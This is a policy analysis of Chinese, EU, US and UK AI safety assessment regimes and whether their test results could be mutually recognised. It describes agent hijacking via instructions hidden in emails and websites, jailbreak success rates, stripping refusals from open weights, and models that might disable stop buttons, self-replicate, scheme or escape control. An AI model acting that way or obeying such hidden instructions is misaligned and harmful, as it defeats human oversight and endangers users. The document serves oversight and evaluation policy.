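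This classification groups very different concerns together. Geopolitechs' summary of the derivative risks includes lost jobs, the electricity use of data centers, students' loss of creativity and an AI beyond human control. Version 1.0 also warned that AI was changing traditional views on employment, fertility and education, and that this threatened "stable performance of traditional social order". Version 2.0 lists nearly 30 risks. Sheehan and Singer find that it keeps the Party's focus on "information content risks" and adds more on weapons and loss of control. A Western reader interested only in the catastrophic risks would have to separate them from political content, falling demand for labor and emotional dependence on chatbots.

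The framework names weapons knowledge and loss of control as separate risks and pairs risks with countermeasures. If TC260 wrote a test for each risk on this list, a foreign regulator could pick out two or three of the results and ignore the rest. That often isn't possible with the 31 risks in the filing standard.

### Weapons knowledge

Version 2.0 warns that society could lose control of the knowledge and skills behind missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to China Daily, it explains that developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge relevant to such weapons. Sheehan and Singer think this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern training inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

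The drafters also worry that extremists and terrorists could obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. As one countermeasure, they propose keeping sensitive data on missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training set.

This would help against the first problem but much less against the second. Suppose the Hangzhou company removes every paper on nerve agents from its training data and then connects the model to a search engine. The model can still find the papers and, if its training data covered enough general chemistry, explain them. Filtering out general chemistry as well would make the model useless to students and pharmaceutical companies. The company would need other safeguards for this case, and somebody would need to test them with the search engine switched on.

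A foreign regulator could check the company's filtering records for evidence that it had made an effort, but would need a dangerous-capability test to find out what the model could still do.

### Loss of control

Version 2.0 has an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, the first of which is human control. Developers should build in a control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the aim is to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. He seems to have helped draft the earlier TC260-003, which lists a Hong Yanqing among its main drafters and his institute among the drafting organizations.

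It is less clear what a tester should look for. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security research center at Tsinghua University, finds no established definition of loss of control for AI in the Chinese literature. It distinguishes two meanings:

- A system no longer operates according to the rules set for it or to what people want.
- People lose the ability to operate and manage the system.

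A one-click stop mainly addresses the second meaning. An inspector can press the button and see whether the service shuts down, as it surely will in most cases. It is harder to find out whether a capable model, given the opportunity, would first disable the button, hide what it was doing or copy itself to another machine. That requires experiments that give the model such an opportunity, like those at Fudan. A company with a working stop button and no such experiments could reasonably say that it had followed the framework's advice.

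### Open models

Many Chinese developers release their model weights, the files anyone needs to run and change a model. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 is the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of doing so. A flaw in a popular base model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can more easily train their own malicious models. As a countermeasure, version 2.0 says only that assessment of such flaws "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

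Open weights are a serious problem for anyone relying on the Chinese filing tests, because a person with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Before release, someone would have to measure what the model can do without its safeguards, because the developer can't take the weights back afterwards.

### How the framework grades risks

Version 1.0 contained only the idea of grading AI systems. Version 2.0 grades risks at five levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to the level of intelligence, the application and the scale of use. The drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme to their own field. Sheehan and Singer call it "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

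A model's grade depends heavily on how a regulator combines the three factors. The Hangzhou company might have a very capable model that 300 engineers use internally, and a much weaker chatbot with 50 million users. The chatbot scores higher on scale and probably attracts more attention from a regulator concerned with public opinion. A regulator concerned with weapons or loss of control would worry more about the internal model. If the regulator averages the factors, the internal model's small scale could offset its dangerous capabilities and give it a moderate grade. Letting a severe capability decide the grade by itself would avoid this.

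### From guidance to binding rules

None of this binds companies. The CAC calls version 2.0 a technical document in its announcement, and Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI risk framework of the US standards agency, NIST. They expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and other regulatory tools much faster than the United States would. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labeling AI-generated content, were in effect by the autumn.

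Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a grading standard, which SESEC lists as *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. Even if the standard is finished, it may not provide a test. A company could use it to place its service at level four without learning how to measure whether the model can help with a pathogen. The title also refers to applications, so a powerful model with no public application might again receive little attention.

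The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, puts AI safety into national legislation. Its new Article 20 first commits the state to supporting AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and then to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. This gives regulators a better legal basis for future rules on severe risks, but the article doesn't name those risks or require developers to test for anything. Complying with it therefore doesn't give a company any new test report to show a foreign authority.

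### The framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025, is the Chinese work closest to Western frontier safety practice. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had also helped draft TC260-003, published it with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that specializes in AI safety. A developer that follows the framework identifies risks, sets thresholds, analyzes and evaluates its models against them, reduces the risks, and keeps the process under review.

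The thresholds are either yellow lines, which give early warning, or red lines, which mark intolerable risks. Below the yellow line a model is in the green zone, where the developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control the release. In the red zone it should suspend development or deployment. Neither version of TC260's framework is known to contain such a clear instruction.

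An analyst places a model in a zone by considering where the model will run, who or what might cause harm, and which capability would make the harm possible. For example, knowledge of pathogens is more dangerous in a public open-weight model than in one that only vetted scientists can use.

The two organizations' companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied this to recent models from China and the United States, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. It covered seven areas, one of which was collusion between AI systems. The main findings for the other six were:

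| Area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |

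No model crossed a red line. The result is least certain for biology and chemistry, because question sets can show that a model knows a lot about laboratory work but not whether a person with little training could use its answers to make something dangerous. The report called for more detailed threat modeling before anyone drew a stronger conclusion.

An update in early 2026 covered cyberattack, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, with harder scenarios and more attention to AI agents. It did not cover biology or chemistry, so a regulator that wanted evidence on nerve agents would have to rely on the older, less certain result, which came from models that developers have since replaced.

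Concordia AI also monitors models continuously. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in November 2025, began with about 50 models from 15 developers in China, the United States and Europe. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score, then combines them into a risk index. In its first report, Concordia found that the highest risk index had risen over the previous year in all four areas.

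The two separate scores are more useful to a foreign regulator than the index. A weak model with poor safeguards and a strong model with good ones could score similarly on the index, but only the strong one would become much more dangerous if someone removed its safeguards. The filing tests don't provide comparable scores.

These tests have limits as evidence for recognition. The testers have no power to approve a model, and a company can file with the CAC without appearing in their reports. Outsiders who test a model through its public interface may also miss abilities that the developer could bring out with better tools or further training. But a foreign laboratory can repeat many of these tests without permission from the Chinese government, especially on open models. It would be relying on a method and published results, which requires less trust than relying on the Chinese regulatory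 system.

### What developers promise and publish

In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others signed the AI Industry Alliance of China's safety commitments, which have 17 signatories. The companies promised, among other things, to set up risk management teams, have people attack their models before release, and be more open about what the models can do. They did not promise to stop at any particular level of danger, so it would be hard to prove that a company had broken its commitments. Zhipu had gone further in May 2024, when it signed international commitments made in Seoul that call on developers to set thresholds for intolerable risks.

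The published results are mostly about refusals. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek judged the model moderately safe on its own, about level with GPT-4o, and safer with DeepSeek's filtering system. It also acknowledged that attackers could make R1 produce plans for explosives, that the model's reasoning made such plans more workable, and that others could weaken its protections by training the public weights further.

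The safety tests in Moonshot's July 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model included requests about chemical and biological weapons and about cybercrime, which the testers repeated using several attack methods. These tests are more relevant to severe hazards than a general content score. But they don't measure how much the model would help a determined attacker, because a model can fail by giving a bad recipe and can pass by refusing even if it could have given a good one.

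Some of the more informative evidence on Alibaba comes from outsiders, such as the Fudan and Shanghai tests. These examples are from 2024 and 2025, and a company may do more testing than it publishes. A foreign regulator should ask a Chinese developer for its dangerous-capability results rather than assume from a short safety section that it has none.

The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but it isn't well suited to collecting such results. It brings together existing Chinese institutions and mainly represents them abroad. It can help foreign officials find the right laboratory, though it can't vouch for that laboratory's tests. Geopolitechs expected in September 2025 that even this representative role would pass to the global AI cooperation organization that China was setting up, which the article calls WAIO.

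Chinese experts know that AI safety testing is immature. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, wrote in January 2026 that AI safety was harder to test than older forms of cybersecurity and data security. It said that defenses were still exploratory and that industry urgently needed a systematic framework for action. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States.

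### Two readings of the evidence

One reading is that frontier risk is becoming a real aim of Chinese regulation. The framework went from a few warnings in 2024 to countermeasures and grades in 2025, and the Cybersecurity Law now refers to AI risk assessment. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic, which suggests that it is more than diplomacy. The CAC released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event, a week before it could have done so at the United Nations, and Chinese standards bodies had already used version 1.0 to plan their work. There is also some evidence of a diplomatic purpose, since version 1.0 cites a diplomatic initiative and both versions came with official English translations.

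Chinese leaders don't have to adopt Western values to want AI systems tested for loss of control and chemical weapons risks. A system that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too, and a terrorist with a chemical weapon is a threat to any government.

The other reading, based on what companies are required to do, is that addressing frontier risk remains voluntary and secondary to content control. A chatbot provider must prepare questions on subversion but doesn't have to prepare any on nerve agents, and the framework standards that came into effect quickly were about labeling content. Geopolitechs adds that the CAC has been slow to issue new binding rules since its rules on generative AI, and that academic debates about AI governance seem to have had limited influence on policy. Sheehan and Singer, who take the framework seriously, still don't expect content control to lose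 its priority, and say that Beijing currently gives more weight to development than to risk.

The second reading better describes the present rules. The first may prove right about future rules, because China has a record of turning guidance into standards within a year or two. The two readings are also partly compatible, since a government can sincerely worry about a hazard for years before deciding how to test for it. The United States has no general legal duty to test for many of these hazards either.

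The planned grading standard is a good place to look for change. If it made a dangerous-capability result decisive for the grade, or if the CAC required each filing to include a separate score for weapons and cyberattack, companies would have to produce the evidence that foreign regulators now lack. More warnings about extreme risk in a version 3.0 would be a much weaker sign of change, because companies could keep filing as before.

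## What Western AI safety assessments protect

If the Hangzhou company takes its model abroad, it will find several Western regimes with different aims. European Union law protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and requires developers of the most capable models to look for severe risks. California and New York have laws aimed at preventing catastrophes. The American federal government and the United Kingdom test models for abilities such as hacking, but neither has a general power to make developers take part. The American government has also tested Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, so an answer that helps a model pass a Chinese assessment can count against it in an American test.

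### The European Union's aims

The EU's AI Act has almost as many aims as the Chinese rules. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists among them a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The Act is also meant to support innovation and make the EU's internal market work better.

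The Act spreads all of this across separate rules, whereas the Chinese filing test puts it into one assessment. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. Systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and medicine, must meet requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a published introduction to the Act, explains that public authorities must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, as must anyone using one to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. Chatbot providers must tell people that they are talking to a machine.

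These duties depend on how the model is used, so a Chinese test on the same subject may not help much. For example, the Hangzhou company's question bank covers gender discrimination, but a European authority examining a hiring tool built on the same model would want to know whether the tool ranks women's applications lower than men's. The model's polite answers about equality are poor evidence of how the tool ranks applications.

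### Models with systemic risk

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most capable ones have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

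Article 55 is binding but short, and the Code of Practice gives developers a more detailed way to comply with it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It has to finish this process before it puts the model on the market, with lighter evaluations during development and monitoring afterwards. The developer draws up its own list of possible risks, but CSET explains that it must always assess these four:

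- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, such as making it easier for someone to build a weapon.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- Cyber offense, such as help with attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

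Manipulation is the risk most likely to cause confusion in a comparison with China. It concerns what a model can do to people through deception or personalized persuasion. Criticizing a government doesn't by itself make a model manipulative, and a model could be dangerously manipulative even while stating every official fact correctly.

Developers must also consider other systemic risks. The *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch responsible AI organization, lists major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples. The EU's assessment is therefore not limited to catastrophic risks, though the part covering the four specified risks nearly is.

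The Code has no equivalent of the Chinese 90 percent pass mark. Developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This suits a field without agreed thresholds, but it makes recognition harder to define. A regulator can't easily say that a Chinese test is as demanding as the European one when two European developers may use different thresholds.

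A Chinese result could still be useful without formal recognition. If the Hangzhou company had a good test of its model's knowledge of nerve agents, it could include the result in the evidence it gives the AI Office. The AI Office would then judge the test on its merits, regardless of who had run it. Samwald and colleagues encourage developers to share evaluation methods, and expect that developers may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the Code's requirements.

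### Article 39 and assessment bodies outside the EU

Article 39 is the AI Act's provision on foreign assessment bodies, and it is much narrower than it may sound. The European Commission's *Article 39* page, which reflects the law as of July 2026, allows a body established in a non-EU country to do the work of a notified body. A notified body is an organization that a member state has designated to check products against EU requirements. The foreign body needs two things:

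- Its country must have concluded an agreement with the Union.
- The body itself must meet the requirements for notified bodies in Article 31, which cover matters such as independence and competence, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

A laboratory in Shanghai therefore can't qualify by itself, however good it is. The Union has long had agreements on product testing with countries such as Japan, Australia and the United States, but no comparable general agreement with China. Recital 127, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* prints with the article, connects the provision to the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade. The recital also encourages the Commission, in Springlex's copy of the Act, to pursue mutual recognition agreements, but does not oblige it to conclude one with any particular country.

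If China and the EU reached an agreement, the Shanghai laboratory could examine AI-equipped medical devices or certain biometric systems for the European market. It would test them against the AI Act, not Chinese rules.

The agreement would not cover the Hangzhou company's chatbot. Notified bodies assess only some high-risk systems, because the developers of most hiring, education and credit systems check their own compliance. A different chapter covers general-purpose models. Under it, the AI Office supervises developers directly and notified bodies have no role. So the provision leaves out the models for which people most often propose recognizing tests of weapons knowledge or loss of control.

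Even where Article 39 applies, there is little to recognize yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has the clearest legal definition of a catastrophe in any of these regimes. It has been in force since January 2026. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

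- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or
- more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

The model must also have done one of the things the law lists: given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

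The wording strongly affects what a test would need to show. If a criminal writes malware with a model's help and carries out the attack personally, the cyberattack provision probably doesn't apply, because a human was in charge. The definition also excludes harm from information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model. To establish a catastrophic risk, a tester would therefore have to show what the model adds to available information, not just that it can answer some textbook chemistry questions.

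California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use, which the Chinese filing system would not cover. But the state doesn't prescribe the tests or approve models before release.

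The revenue threshold could exclude some important Chinese developers even if they did business in California. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the federal testing center described below, gives the Beijing company's 2025 revenue as $105 million. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it follows California's law closely on what counts as a catastrophic risk and which developers have the main duties. But developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

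Illinois has legislated on more ordinary harms as well. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, and a 2025 law restricts the use of AI in therapy. New York and California have rules for companion chatbots, including protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts. These laws resemble the consumer-protection parts of China's rules more than they resemble SB 53.

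### Voluntary testing by the American federal government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small testing unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It tests American models by agreement with their developers, but it can test open Chinese models without the developers' permission because it can download the weights.

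The center is the body that a foreign regulator would most naturally approach, but its position is unusually unsettled. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a unit with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

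The administration has other voluntary arrangements. In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalized a framework for testing advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House published neither the document nor the metrics. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, President Trump asked leading companies to sign a voluntary safety pact. The Associated Press reports that his administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance.

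A Chinese regulator would have good reason to refuse an American federal assessment, even if the American testers were competent and honest. It couldn't read the criteria, and it would have no law to compare with its own.

The unit continues to work on severe hazards. With Scale AI, it developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the roughly 30 models Scale tested were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the scores more reliable but harder for a foreign regulator to check.

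### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, and looks for signs that people could lose control of them. It also tries to break the models' safeguards and studies their ability to persuade people. In February 2025, the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its agenda is therefore more focused on catastrophic risks than the EU's.

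The institute is not a regulator. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it doesn't certify models as safe or decide whether companies may release them. A good result gives a developer useful evidence but no legal right. The UK has no general law requiring assessments of frontier models, so before recognizing a Chinese one, it would have to decide what that assessment was replacing.

Even without such a law, the institute was able to agree with its American counterpart, CAISI, on a test and a result, and neither government had to accept the other's law. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) examined a model by the Chinese company Moonshot. One test was a simulated attack on a corporate network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American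 models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has tested Chinese models for qualities that both countries want and for one on which they want opposite things. The evaluations also changed considerably between September 2025 and July 2026:

| Published | Chinese model | Main US comparison models | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaking and safeguards | Party narratives |
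|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | R1-0528 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than US frontier models | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests, US models 8% | Four times as many as US models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Not reported | Not reported | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
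| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | No success with public attacks | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests but no exploit-building tasks | Not reported |
| July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | Leading US cyber models | Not reported | Did not prevent attempts at exploit development | Not reported |

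CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack that hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes simulations in which hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. These agents used R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models evaluated.

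Jailbreaking means getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The figures of 94 and 8 percent come from openly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreaking technique. No government has an obvious interest in a chatbot this easy to misuse, and the Chinese national standard also includes an instruction for companies to watch for malicious inputs.

The results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded. In a longer test with attacks that an automated system kept improving, GLM-5.2 did better than the other open-weight models but worse than the closed American ones. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American models.

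In CAISI's cyberattack tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to work through an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A regulator that saw only the first result would probably think the model had good safeguards. Chinese filing tests, which also rely on questions and refusals, could miss the same problem.

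A Just Security article arguing for restrictions on Chinese developers describes Chinese models' safeguards as consistently weak. That description fits DeepSeek's 2025 results better than it fits GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

### Agreement with Party narratives

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", as quoted by Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman. CAISI used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics in its evaluation of DeepSeek, according to iHLS.

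The percentages behind "four times as many" narratives were low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated the Party narratives CAISI was looking for 5 percent of the time in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models.

The later results for Kimi K2 Thinking also varied by language. CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of Party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since testing DeepSeek, so it warns against comparing the two models' scores directly.

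If someone asks the Hangzhou company's chatbot about the suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and it repeats the official account, the answer probably passes the Chinese assessment but raises the chatbot's score for Party alignment in the American one, which treats such alignment as a defect. A full account of the killings would lower that score, but it could fail the Chinese assessment as subversion or harm to the country's image.

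A model might satisfy both tests on a few questions by refusing to answer, as long as it stays within the Chinese limit on unnecessary refusals. The Kimi results suggest that the same model may behave quite differently in English than in Chinese. The two tests seem to conflict most in Chinese, the language in which the Chinese authorities are likely to look most closely.

### Problems with the design

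CAISI tested whether models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. As far as the published results show, it didn't test whether American models repeat misleading claims by the American government. The results therefore support the claim that DeepSeek repeats more Party narratives than GPT-5 does, but not that it is more politically biased overall. However, Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes the measure as counting "inaccurate and misleading" responses, so it was meant to cover facts and not only opinions.

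The safeguard comparisons have a different weakness. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on its own servers, but tested the American models as the public receives them, with any extra filters their developers had added. Z.ai's own service might have done better, and CAISI acknowledges that tests through the developer's interface could give different results. The comparison is reasonable for judging what someone gets by downloading the weights, but less so for comparing two companies' chatbots. CAISI also cautions that users of an open model can remove its refusals.

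Test selection can make a large difference too. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026), which included private tests, put it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it is less likely to have chosen them to make DeepSeek look bad. A regulator that didn't look at the tests would still get a very different picture of Chinese developers' progress depending on which results it accepted.

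The presentation of the first report made it easy to dismiss as politics. NIST's announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates", and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI". This doesn't make the hijacking results wrong, but a Chinese regulator could have used them more easily if they had been published separately from the political test and the trade rhetoric.

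CAISI's published evaluations from May and July 2026 contain no results on Party narratives. Khanna complained to Lutnick about this in August and asked whether the tests would resume. It is unclear whether CAISI stopped running them or only stopped publishing them. The May and July reports are, perhaps by accident, better models for an exchange with China than the earlier ones, because they focus on capabilities and security.

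### Western rules on content

Western governments also control what AI systems may produce. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content, including terrorist propaganda and, in several member states, Holocaust denial. The largest platforms must also assess risks to elections and public debate. The AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to cause significant harm. From 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus adds bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 prohibits publishing such intimate images and requires platforms to remove them.

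The American rule closest to political control is Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that developers shouldn't build into them. A government that favors one side of a political dispute is poorly placed to define neutrality, so developers have reason to worry about how officials will apply the order.

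These rules are still much narrower than China's. European law targets listed categories of illegal speech and leaves people free to call for a different government or political system. The "woke AI" order covers what the government buys. A developer that ignores it may lose a federal contract but can keep selling the same model to everyone else. In China, political content is part of the filing a company needs before it can launch a public chatbot.

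Legal remedies also differ. A developer can challenge a European Commission fine in the EU's courts, and users can contest a platform's decision to remove their posts. In the United States, a company can ask a court to strike down a speech restriction under the First Amendment. A Chinese company can sue a government agency over an administrative decision, but Chinese courts do not strike down content rules for violating freedom of speech. Some European rules are vague enough to discourage lawful speech, as American officials have complained, and an independent court can correct this only after someone brings a case.

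### The aims compared

The table below covers rules and government testing specific to AI, along with the Chinese research frameworks discussed earlier. General laws on equality, fraud or privacy may still apply where an entry is marked "absent". "Binding" means that the law imposes some duty on developers or users of AI, not that a model has to reach a particular score. Some of these duties begin only in 2027 or later.

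| Aim | China, binding rules | China, voluntary frameworks | EU | US states | US federal | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing help with mass-casualty weapons | Absent | Voluntary | Binding | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Preventing major cyberattacks | Absent | Voluntary | Binding | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Keeping models under human control | Absent | Voluntary | Binding | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |
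| Limiting models' ability to manipulate large groups | Absent | Voluntary | Binding | Absent | Absent | Voluntary |
| Preventing discrimination | Binding | Voluntary | Binding | Binding in some states | Absent | Absent |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI | Binding | Voluntary | Binding | Binding in some states | Absent | Absent |
| Preventing sexual deepfakes | Binding | Voluntary | Binding | Binding in many states | Binding | Binding |
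| Controlling the political viewpoint of answers | Binding | Voluntary | Absent | Absent | Binding for federal contracts only | Absent |

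## Distrust and different aims as causes of non-recognition

A Western regulator could reject the Hangzhou company's test report because it doubts that the report is true. It could also trust the report but find that it doesn't cover what the regulator's own law requires. Inspections and repeat tests can reduce the doubt, but they can't make up for a test that has no questions about nerve agents. For Chinese assessments of generative AI, different aims are the main obstacle to recognising filings with the CAC, while distrust matters more for research reports on dangerous capabilities.

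### Telling the two explanations apart

A regulator that distrusts an assessment may suspect that the laboratory left out its worst results, tested a safer version than the one on sale, or changed a finding after a call from a ministry. If any of these suspicions is correct, the report is false or misleading. When regulators have different aims, even an accurate and complete report can leave the regulator without the information it needs.

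One way to distinguish distrust from different aims is to have another laboratory run the same test. Suppose a laboratory in Rotterdam that the regulator already trusts runs the Chinese test and gets the same result. If the regulator accepts this result, distrust was the obstacle. If it still refuses, the test doesn't serve its purposes. Similarly, if the regulator would accept the Chinese laboratory's results on the regulator's own test, it doesn't distrust the laboratory.

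Western regulators would still not accept a filing score if it came from Rotterdam, because it includes no separate result for weapons. But most would probably welcome the results of the cyberattack tests by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI if they came from Rotterdam, so if regulators ignore those results when they come from Shanghai, distrust is a large part of the reason.

Some refusals fit neither explanation. A government may withhold recognition to gain leverage in negotiations, and would then refuse even a trustworthy report on the right question. Refusals of reports from an honest but careless laboratory are also hard to classify, because the regulator doubts the report just as it would doubt a dishonest laboratory's, but the remedy is better training.

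### A worked example

Suppose that 10 percent of the models developers bring to a regulator are dangerous, and that every model comes with a test report. Let h be the chance that a report is honest, and s the chance that an honest test catches a dangerous model. For simplicity, assume that dishonest reports always show a pass and that safe models always pass.

A report stops a dangerous model only if it is honest and the test catches the danger, which has a probability of h × s. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is therefore:

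0.1(1 − hs) / [0.1(1 − hs) + 0.9]

Without any report, the chance of danger is 10 percent. The table shows what a pass does to that figure.

| Chance that the report is honest (h) | Chance that an honest test catches a dangerous model (s) | Share of dangerous models stopped | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 45% | 5.8% |
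| 0.95 | 0.9 | 85.5% | 1.6% |

The top two rows describe a test that mostly covers subjects other than the hazard. Raising trust in the report from 50% to 100% lowers the risk by less than half a percentage point, because even an honest report contains little information about the hazard. If the test has no questions on the hazard, s is zero and honesty makes no difference. A regulator worried about nerve agents could face this situation with a CAC filing.

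A well-aimed test from a half-trusted laboratory leaves a lower risk, 5.8 percent, but the large reduction comes only when the test is well aimed and the laboratory is trusted. Because h and s enter the formula in the same way, the example doesn't show that aims matter more than honesty in general. An excellent test from a laboratory that is honest only one time in ten leaves the risk at 9.2 percent.

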